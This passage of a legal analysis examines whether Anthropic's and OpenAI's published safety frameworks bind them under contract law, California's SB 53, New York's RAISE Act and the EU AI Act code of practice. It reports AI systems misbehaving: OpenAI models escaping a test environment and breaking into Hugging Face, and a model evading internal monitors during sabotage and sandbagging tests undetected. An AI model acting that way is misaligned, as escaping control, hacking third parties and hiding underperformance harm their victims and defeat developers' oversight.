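A contract requires an offer to an identifiable person or group, acceptance, and an exchange in which each side gives something. A member of the public who read the policy gave Anthropic nothing in return. Courts have rejected similar claims over website privacy policies. In 2004 a federal court in Minnesota dismissed a contract claim by passengers of Northwest Airlines, which had given their data to NASA despite a privacy statement on its website. The judge treated the statement as a general description of company policy and noted that the passengers did not claim to have read it.

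A business customer has a paid contract with Anthropic, but the safety policy is probably not part of it. Commercial software contracts usually include a clause saying that the written document is the entire agreement, which excludes promises made elsewhere. A large customer could negotiate a term requiring Anthropic to follow the policy, and breaking the policy would then be an ordinary breach of contract. If the term referred to version 2.2, the rewrite would not release Anthropic from it, but if the term referred to the policy "as amended from time to time", the rewrite probably would.

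The employee has the best argument of the three, because California courts sometimes treat an employer's policies as part of the employment contract. The closest precedent is *Asmus v. Pacific Bell*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 2000. In 1986 the company told its managers it would find them other posts if their jobs disappeared, as long as no change materially affected its business plan. It withdrew the policy in 1992. The court held that an employer can end an open-ended policy if it has kept it for a reasonable time, gives reasonable notice and does not interfere with benefits staff have already earned. It also held that managers who stayed on had accepted the new terms.

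Anthropic would probably win under that rule, even though its rewrite took effect the day it was announced and Pacific Bell gave about six months' notice before ending its policy. An employee would also have to show that the pause promise was a term of their employment. That promise was about what Anthropic would do with its models, rather than about employees' own jobs, as Pacific Bell's promise to its managers was.

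The policy's provisions on staff are better candidates for a legal claim. Anthropic promises not to retaliate against employees who report violations, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns in public. If Anthropic dismissed an engineer for reporting that the company had skipped a model's tests, the engineer could argue that it had broken a promise about how it would treat its staff.

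### Promissory estoppel

Promissory estoppel allows a court to enforce a promise that was not part of a bargain. The claimant must show that the promise was clear, that they relied on it reasonably and foreseeably, and that they lost something as a result. In *Toscano v. Greene Music* (2004), a man resigned from his job because he had been promised one by another company, which then withdrew its offer. A California appeal court held that he could claim the wages he would have earned in his old job, even though his old employer could have dismissed him at any time.

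An engineer who turned down a better-paid job because Anthropic had promised to pause could make a similar argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down. This makes it hard for Anthropic to deny that it could foresee such reliance. Amodei does not say that the practice was the pause promise, so the engineer would need their own evidence of relying on it, such as an email to the recruiter.

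The engineer would then have to show that it was reasonable to rely on the promise. The promise depended on what Anthropic considered an acceptable risk, contained the exception for rivals, and appeared in a policy that the company revised repeatedly. Anthropic says it always intended the policy to be a living document. thezvi considers it misleading to call the rewrite a natural extension of that idea, but concedes that Anthropic had technically reserved the right to make it. A court could well conclude that a recruit was entitled to expect Anthropic to follow whichever version was in force and to publish any changes, but not to keep the same version forever.

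Proving a loss would be no easier. Someone who joined in 2024 worked under the old promise until February 2026 and could have resigned then. If Anthropic had paid them partly in shares, they would struggle to show that joining had left them poorer, since the company was worth about $1.3 trillion soon after it went public.

Customers may also have relied on the promise, and Amodei says that Anthropic's responsible practices sometimes attract them. Suppose a hospital built its records system around Claude because of those practices and now wants to recover the cost of switching suppliers. Claude works as well as it did before the rewrite, so the court would ask why the hospital had to switch. Courts are also reluctant to use promissory estoppel to add a promise to a written contract that already covers the relationship.

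Members of the public may have relied on Anthropic's promise to restrain itself. A campaigner, for example, might have recommended the company to young researchers or spent less time lobbying for regulation. Such decisions may matter a great deal to the people who made them, but they rarely produce a financial loss that a court could measure.

### Promissory fraud

A promise is fraudulent if the person making it does not intend to keep it and wants someone else to act on it. The claimant must also have justifiably relied on it and suffered a loss. In *Lazar v. Superior Court* (1996), a man said a company had persuaded him to leave New York for a job in Los Angeles by promising him security and pay rises, while concealing its financial problems and a planned merger that would probably eliminate his post. The California Supreme Court allowed his fraud claim to proceed.

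The California Supreme Court ruled in *Tenzer v. Superscope* (1985) that a claimant needs more evidence than a broken promise to show that the defendant never meant to keep it.

The most useful passage for a claimant is in Anthropic's explanation of the rewrite. Anthropic writes that when it designed the original policy, it recognised that some of the later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible for it to achieve alone, and hoped governments would help by then. A claimant could argue that the company promised something it knew it could not deliver.

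I don't think this is enough on its own.

 

Anthropic had promised to hold models back until the safeguards existed, which it could always do by not building the models. Knowing that the safeguards might be out of reach meant knowing that the promise could become very expensive to keep, which is different from planning to break it. Anthropic also spent money on compliance, building classifiers to block dangerous requests and putting its ASL-3 safeguards into effect, which suggests that it took the policy seriously at the time.

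An employee's fraud claim would be much stronger with evidence that Anthropic kept citing the promise to recruits after deciding to drop it. For example, if its leaders had made that decision in late 2025 and recruiters had cited the promise until February, anyone hired in between could argue that the company had misled them. There is no public evidence that this happened.

A customer who signed a contract in those months could use the same evidence. An entire-agreement clause would not necessarily defeat the claim, because the California Supreme Court held in *Riverisland Cold Storage* (2013) that a party can introduce evidence of a fraudulent promise even if it contradicts the written contract. The customer would still have to show a loss. A member of the public would have to show both a loss and that Anthropic meant people like them to act on the promise.

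### Why an open change is harder to attack

If Anthropic had left version 2.2 on its website and quietly trained a dangerous model without the required safeguards, recruits and customers would have kept reading a false account of what the company was doing. Those who relied on that account and lost money might have had a fraud claim, and the FTC could have alleged deception without proving that anyone relied on it.

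Announcing a policy change removes most of this liability. Staff and customers who join afterwards cannot claim that the old text misled them, and existing ones can decide whether to leave. The company's amendment clause also allows the change.

But as with Gateway, a new policy does not excuse earlier breaches of the old one, so Anthropic could still be liable if documents showed that executives had released a model before the rewrite without the required safeguards. thezvi suspects that by the time of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic was mostly relying on whether its own arguments seemed reasonable. This criticizes how Anthropic made decisions but does not show that it knowingly broke the policy. Anthropic says it applied the relevant safeguards as a precaution when it was unsure whether a model had passed a threshold.

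The timing of smaller amendments could also matter. Anthropic said it made its May 2025 change on insiders because the threats ASL-3 was meant to address did not warrant protection against insiders. If internal messages showed that the company made the change because it was about to miss its own standard, a claimant could argue that the amendment was meant to hide a failure. The public changelog would still help Anthropic, since anyone could see what it had removed.

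### The separate compliance framework

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework two months before it rewrote its voluntary policy. The company says that in the voluntary policy it gives "catastrophic risk" its plain meaning, and that it deals with statutory definitions in separate compliance documents.

This division lets Anthropic change its voluntary policy without changing its SB 53 compliance framework, which is subject to that law's rules on publishing and justifying changes. It also gives any developer a reason to put cautious, easily met commitments in the compliance framework and more ambitious ones in the voluntary policy. thezvi wonders whether Anthropic describes its roadmap items as goals in order to avoid violating SB 53 or New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act.

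Even though the policy is labeled voluntary, it could still help someone suing for negligence. Anthropic says the policy reflects "what we believe best practices should be". An injured person could show a jury that sentence as evidence of what a careful developer would do, and Anthropic would find it awkward to reply that the precautions were unreasonable. Anthropic also says that the voluntary policy "may serve some regulatory requirements", so the documents are not completely separate. A state could argue that the parts serving those requirements are binding, whatever the company calls them.

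The documents also cover different risks. According to Anthropic's Transparency Hub, the compliance framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage and loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The voluntary policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Failing to test a model's hacking abilities is therefore more likely to lead to a claim under the statute than failing to respond to the automated-research threshold, which the hub lists only under the voluntary policy.

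## OpenAI's releases and the state laws that make a safety framework binding

Under SB 53, California only has to show that a large developer failed to follow its own published framework, which is a simpler claim than anyone has against Anthropic for rewriting its safety policy. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has accused OpenAI of breaking the law this way several times in 2026. OpenAI denies it, and the dispute is largely about what OpenAI's documents mean.

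### What SB 53 requires

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full act. The act covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply to large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

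The act requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human supervision in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

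The framework has to describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies as a result, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of models it uses only internally. The act sets almost no minimum standards for these subjects. For example, a developer that wrote "we consult outside assessors when we think it useful" would arguably have covered its use of outside assessors.

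A large developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, summarising the risk assessments it made under its framework and their results. A system card, the safety report that usually accompanies a model, can serve as the transparency report. The developer must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, so it may weaken a promise as long as it does so openly.

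The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. For large developers, the ban includes statements about whether they comply with their frameworks. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, but this exemption covers only statements. A developer that honestly misreads its framework and leaves out a required safeguard has still broken the framework, even if it is not liable for claiming to have complied.

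Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, or if the damage is catastrophic. A model deceiving its developer to get around its controls also counts if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A developer whose agents broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone might therefore not have to report it.

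A developer may not punish employees who assess or manage the risk of such incidents if they report a violation of the act to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can investigate it. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and normally share those reports with officers and directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

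A large developer that does not follow its framework, makes a prohibited statement, or fails to publish or report what the act requires faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The act does not specify how to count violations, so a developer that released three models, each without four required assessments, might have committed three violations or twelve.

### Who can enforce it

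Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. Employees who suffer retaliation can bring their own cases, but SB 53 gives nobody else a right to sue.

A private claimant might avoid this problem by using the UCL, which allows claims over business practices that break another law. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), the California Supreme Court let an organisation use the UCL against shops it accused of selling cigarettes to minors, although the criminal law against such sales gave it no right to sue. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the court let customers base a UCL claim on a federal banking law after Congress had repealed the private right to sue under it.

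A developer would reply that the legislature reserved enforcement for the attorney general. The same court accepted a similar limit in *Zhang v. Superior Court* (2013), where it said that claimants cannot use the UCL simply to enforce a statute on insurance practices that the state's insurance commissioner administers. But the text of SB 53 favours the claimant. It reserves only the civil penalty for the attorney general and adds that its duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law." It also lacks the provision in California's consumer privacy act that expressly prevents people from using that act as the basis for a private claim under another law.

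Even if this worked, most claimants would gain little. They would need to have lost money or property because of the breach, and under the UCL they could get refunds and court orders but not damages. The route may be more useful to public prosecutors. District attorneys and some city attorneys can sue under the UCL for court orders and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so an office that has no power to seek SB 53's own penalties could probably still sue a developer over its framework.

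No penalty under SB 53 appears to have been announced so far. In February 2026 the attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the misalignment safeguards

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model that the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI explained in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this level but could not rule it out.

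OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a table with separate columns for capability thresholds, the risks they create and the safeguards they require. For High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards include protections "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment", which are meant to stop a model from acting against its developer's intentions, for example by sabotaging research. The safeguards column does not mention autonomy, although the risk column describes what could happen "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", meaning the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

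The Midas Project argued that the High rating was enough to require the safeguards and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that a model needed them only if it also had long-range autonomy, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that its wording was "ambiguous" and that it would clarify its intended meaning in future versions.

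Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, responded that the text did not look ambiguous to him. Encode has a stake in the law, since an analysis for the California Legislature lists it as one of the bill's three sources. But the April 2025 post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had interpreted the text in much the same way long before the dispute. It concluded that High cyber capability would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. The word "probably" slightly supports OpenAI's position, because it suggests that a careful reader had doubts before anyone had a reason to argue.

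An appendix to the framework also makes OpenAI's reading harder to defend. It lists ways for OpenAI to establish that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient, and one is to show that the model cannot act autonomously. Listing this option would be pointless if a model without long-range autonomy needed no such safeguards. OpenAI could answer that it describes the appendix as illustrative.

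The appendix gives OpenAI a second defence, that it met the requirement by showing that the model lacked autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts supported this. But the appendix suggests testing long-range autonomy itself, and OpenAI conceded in the system card that it had no robust way to do so. It also conceded that it monitored internally used models after the fact, and that this monitoring would not have been adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

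OpenAI might also deny that the Preparedness Framework was its framework under SB 53. That would be awkward because it would suggest that OpenAI had no published framework from January, when the law began requiring one, until May, when it published its separate compliance document. In its reported replies, OpenAI disputed what the Preparedness Framework meant but did not argue that it was free to ignore the document.

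### How a court might read a developer's own words

Judges do not seem to have interpreted a safety framework under SB 53 yet, so they would have to borrow from other areas of law. In contract cases, California courts can resolve a remaining ambiguity against the party that caused it. A framework is not a contract with the state, but the same reasoning easily applies, because OpenAI wrote its framework and could have added "if the model also has long-range autonomy" to the safeguards column. Consumer law supports the same result, since a statement can be deceptive even if one of its meanings is accurate.

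OpenAI's best counterargument is that courts are reluctant to penalise anyone under a rule that did not give fair warning. That principle mainly protects people from unclear government rules, and a company would have trouble arguing that its own policy did not give it fair warning.

A California court would probably consider evidence from outside the document, as it does in contract cases when the words can reasonably be read in more than one way. OpenAI's private intention would count for little unless the company had expressed it. OpenAI would therefore want to produce minutes from 2025 in which its safety staff treated autonomy as a separate condition. The state would look for plans from that year to build misalignment safeguards for the first model with a High cyber rating, whether or not it was autonomous.

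The clarification in the system card is weaker evidence, because OpenAI published it when the narrower reading already suited the company. In *SuperValu* (2023), a case about pharmacies accused of overcharging government health programmes, the US Supreme Court held that liability for fraud depended on what the defendants believed when they submitted their claims, not on a reasonable interpretation they thought of afterwards. SB 53 does not require proof of fraud, but a court could use similar reasoning to decide whether OpenAI acted in good faith when it said it had complied.

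OpenAI did not claim that its clarification amended the framework. It said that the text had always had the clarified meaning and that it would improve the wording later, so the old wording was still in force on the day of the release. SB 53 allows a developer to publish a changed framework up to 30 days after changing it. In theory, a company could therefore drop a safeguard, release a model the same day and tell the public a month later. A court might well reject that reading, since the act requires developers to comply with a framework that they have published.

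California would probably have the better argument on the text alone. The penalty might still be modest, because it depends on severity and nobody has shown that the missing safeguards caused any harm in February.

### The July 2026 incident and the promise to halt development

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Several experts thought the models had reached "Critical", the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*).

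Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

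Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said that on a plain reading the models had crossed the threshold, because they had worked independently over a weekend and combined several unknown flaws. But he acknowledged that the flaws might not have covered "all severity levels" if that phrase includes taking control of the core of an operating system. The wording about novel strategies seems to fit better, since the models worked out the attack themselves. A court would still have to decide whether the strategy was novel and whether Hugging Face was a hardened target.

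OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models were Critical and said that it was reviewing the incident with external advisers. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the break-in and the preliminary evidence that its upcoming Astra model might be Critical as separate developments. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) called Astra the first model the company was designating Critical, so evidently neither of the models involved in the break-in had that rating at the time.

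The Preparedness Framework leaves the rating to OpenAI. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the evidence and recommends a rating, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI could argue that its duty to halt development begins only when it makes that decision, but the company wrote that extra safeguards are necessary when a model "reaches" the threshold. The promise would be worth very little if OpenAI could postpone the duty by postponing the rating.

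Whether OpenAI kept the promise also depends on what it stopped. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company paused some frontier training after the incident, including training related to Astra, while it strengthened its controls. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company paused workloads that did not comply with its new safeguards until they did. These pauses may fall short of halting development, but the promise lasted only until OpenAI had specified Critical-level standards, which is much easier than meeting them. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI promised safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk while it develops a Critical model. A claimant would need to know when a model first reached the threshold, when OpenAI settled on its standards, and what work continued in between.

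The incident also undermined the defence OpenAI used in February. The company had rated GPT-5.6 High for cybersecurity, and the models involved reportedly operated independently for days. Johnston argued that they clearly had long-range autonomy, so even on OpenAI's reading they needed misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. According to Axios, OpenAI said publicly that its production safeguards would have prevented the break-in, but the disputed promise concerned models used inside the company. By September, OpenAI accepted that Astra's combination of cyber capabilities and autonomy required safeguards even for internal deployment.

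A claim under SB 53 faces a larger obstacle because the framework OpenAI named under the act contains no promise to halt development. That framework is a separate compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May 2026. Its closest passage states that a model "may be approved for continued development and internal use" if the remaining risk is acceptable. California would have to infer that OpenAI must stop work on models whose remaining risk is not acceptable.

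California could argue that the Preparedness Framework is binding as well. The act defines a framework as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, and the Preparedness Framework fits that definition. OpenAI also wrote that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices". OpenAI would answer that the act lets developers choose which document binds them, and that penalising them for breaching a second, voluntary one would discourage them from promising more than the law requires. That concern is reasonable, and a court might share it.

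The ban on misleading statements covers any statement a developer makes about how it manages catastrophic risk, regardless of which framework is binding. If OpenAI had knowingly continued to develop a Critical model without the promised standards while still promising on its website to halt, the state could have called the website misleading. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did this.

### The missing risk tiers

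The Midas Project's September 2026 complaint concerns the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI accepts as its SB 53 framework. OpenAI uses three tiers to describe how dangerous a model's capabilities are, and has set them for cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. It lists harmful manipulation as a fourth risk, but its approach to that risk is still exploratory and it has not defined any tiers for it.

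*OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not assign tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI replied that it was confident in its compliance. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements".

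This reply is partly convincing for cyberattacks. OpenAI rated Astra Critical under the Preparedness Framework, and Tier 3 is defined almost identically, so anyone who reads both documents can work out the tier. Loss of control is harder for OpenAI to explain, because the Preparedness Framework has no category for it and covers only parts of the problem, such as AI systems that improve themselves.

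The Frontier Governance Framework leaves OpenAI more discretion than the accusation suggests. OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and that, when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk, "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". Neither statement commits OpenAI to publishing a tier for each model. But OpenAI also committed to documenting its assessment results in a report, which it equated with the transparency report under SB 53. The act requires that report to summarise the assessments made under the framework, and their results, by the time the model is released.

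California would therefore need to find out whether OpenAI's staff reviewed the loss-of-control tiers for Astra. If they did but left the result out of the published report, the company may have broken its duty to publish. If they didn't, it probably broke its framework, and its statement that it reviews the tiers would also be false. OpenAI could hardly defend that statement as a good-faith mistake, since it describes the company's own routine.

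OpenAI might argue that assigning a loss-of-control tier was not practicable, since it had warned that most of those tiers were exploratory. But it had also written that it "currently" estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. A court would want to know how it made those estimates if the tiers were unusable.

The omission matters because Astra's published test results leave its tier unclear. One feature of a Tier 2 model is that it can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. OpenAI reported that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when asked to carry out sabotage, and could remain undetected when deliberately underperforming in tests. According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, the Midas Project complains that outsiders cannot tell whether Astra has the safeguards that its tier requires.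 Publishing the tier might not settle this, because OpenAI did not specify safeguards for each tier and promised only "appropriate" measures that reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

### New York's RAISE Act and federal pre-emption

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, as in California, but it rises to $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers and can make rules, so New York may eventually specify details that California leaves to the companies.

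In other respects New York's act is weaker, as it lacks whistleblower protections like those in SB 53. Private claimants would also struggle to base a lawsuit on a violation of the act, because New York's main consumer law lets them sue over deceptive practices but not over all unlawful ones. Once both acts are in force, a developer that ignores its framework could face penalties in both states for the same release.

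The federal government has tried several times to block or override state AI laws (pre-emption). In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Gallagher notes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws but proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a more recent discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan.

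None of these steps has displaced SB 53. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, and a draft bill has no legal force. If Congress passed an overriding statute, SB 53 would stop applying wherever that statute pre-empted it, as its own text provides. Claims under general consumer law might survive, depending on how Congress worded the statute.

A developer could also challenge SB 53 under the First Amendment. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A developer might similarly object to having to publish its views on catastrophic risk. California could reply that SB 53 mostly concerns how companies test and secure their own products, which is less politically contentious than what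 counts as disinformation.

### Whether these laws reward weak promises

A developer risks more liability when it promises more, especially if the promise is exact. In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI, which makes the Grok models, promised not to deploy any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Under SB 53, a court could compare the two numbers, but it would find it much harder to decide whether OpenAI's safeguards were "appropriate".

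Gallagher, who works for the Midas Project, argues that companies left to write their own rules will converge on the weakest ones. She points to Anthropic's separate compliance framework, which she considers much thinner than its voluntary policy. OpenAI's two documents support her argument, because OpenAI promises to halt development only in the one it does not treat as its SB 53 framework.

Even the Preparedness Framework leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argue in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that it does not ensure any particular practice for reducing risk. The framework allows OpenAI's chief executive to accept the remaining risk of a release and to decide without the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, but it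 must announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk.

The main reply is that publication exposes weak frameworks. Anyone can see that the Frontier Governance Framework lacks the promise to halt, and the Midas Project noticed the missing tiers by reading OpenAI's publications. A developer that weakens its framework has to justify the change in public. Gallagher also cites the AI policy writer Dean Ball, who thinks SB 53's flexibility is arguably a strength because the technology changes too quickly for legislators to set the best standards. The Institute for Security and Technology raises a related difficulty with a proposed federal framework, which would depend on certified assessors and ways to measure loss of control, neither of which exists yet.

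Publishing a safety framework does more to expose weak promises than to show whether a developer kept strong ones. Google had committed to new evaluations when an update brought meaningful new capabilities. In February 2026 it updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. According to Gallagher, Google first told the Midas Project that its earlier evaluations applied, then said it had run additional ones. Outsiders could not verify this. SB 53 does not require an independent audit, so the state may depend on employees to reveal skipped tests.

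The penalties are also small for companies of this size. Gallagher compares the $1 million maximum with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion. A developer that expected to earn more than $1 million by releasing a model a day early could treat the penalty as a business expense. However, a public finding that it had broken its own safety rules might cost it more than the penalty in lost customers and later lawsuits.

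Legislators could give companies less reason to make weak promises by setting some duties themselves. In August 2026, OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California to expand the law to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Companies could not avoid these duties by promising less in their frameworks. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, warned that the cost of complying could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. The act's $500 million revenue threshold would exempt most of them unless California lowered it.

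## The European Union: what signing the AI code of practice commits a company to

Unlike SB 53, the EU's AI Act does not require large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. It gives developers of the most capable models some general safety duties, and those that sign a voluntary code of practice also promise to write a framework and carry it out. A signatory that ignores its framework risks an investigation by the European Commission, the EU's executive. If it also told consumers that it was bound by the code, it may have broken a 2005 consumer rule that specifically covers such conduct.

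### What the Act requires and what the Code adds

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. According to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act presumes a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53. Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity.

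Article 55 gives little detail on how to do any of this. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, expands it into ten commitments. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* compares the framework the Code requires to the safety policies companies already had. The framework must define measurable tiers of risk, describe the safeguards needed at each tier, and estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has already reached.

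Signatories also promise to "implement the processes and measures outlined in their Framework", so a company that breaches its own framework also breaches the Code. At least once a year, signatories must review whether they have followed the framework and record any departures and the reasons for them, and an investigator would probably ask for that record first.

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Anthropic, a signatory, withdrew a similar promise from its voluntary policy in February 2026. The measure contains no exception for what competitors do. However, each company writes its own test of what is acceptable and could try to include competitors' behaviour in it. The company would still have to justify to the Commission's AI Office why the resulting risk was acceptable.

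Signatories give the AI Office their unredacted framework within five business days of its approval. By the time a model goes on the market, they must normally also have given the Office a Model Report, which explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and what would invalidate that conclusion. The report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which makes it harder for a company to show only flattering examples. Signatories publish only summaries of the two documents, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

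The deadlines for reporting incidents are shorter than California's. A signatory has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. The Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI might not have had to report under SB 53, looks like it would fall under the five-day deadline. But the AI Act excludes testing before a model reaches the market, so OpenAI could argue that it did not cover the unreleased model involved.

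The Code can be stricter than SB 53. It requires risk tiers for four specified risks, including harmful manipulation, and lets companies use other criteria only for risks outside that list. OpenAI's published Frontier Governance Framework, for example, has no tiers for manipulation, so it appears to fall short of the Code unless OpenAI gave the AI Office a fuller version.

### Who signed and what signing changes

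The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. Kroet (2025) reports that the company said the Code restricts innovation. The Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list either.

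Refusing to sign does not exempt a company from Article 55. A signatory can point to the Code to show that it complies, while Meta, which did not sign, must devise its own method and persuade the Commission that the method is adequate. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that have not signed must report the measures they have taken to the AI Office. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

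Signing the Code gives a company only limited legal protection. The Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the July 2026 revision of the AI Act known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, states that such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of compliance. Official European technical standards will create that presumption and, once they exist, will replace the Code as the main way to demonstrate compliance. The revision also removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity across the EU, so the Commission can no longer extend the Code to Meta that way.

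Breaking the Code is not an offence in itself. If a signatory reported a serious cyberattack after eight days instead of the Code's five, the Commission could fine it only by showing that eight days was an "undue delay" under Article 55. The Code would be strong evidence, since the company had agreed that five days was achievable. The same applies to a skipped test or a missing safeguard.

The Act requires the Commission to take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. It does not specify whether they should raise or lower the fine, though most commentators treat them as a reason to lower it for signatories. A company that promised a precaution and knowingly left it out could be fined more than one that never promised it.

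### Enforcement powers and fines

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2, 2026. Models already on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, to December 2027 and August 2028, but did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

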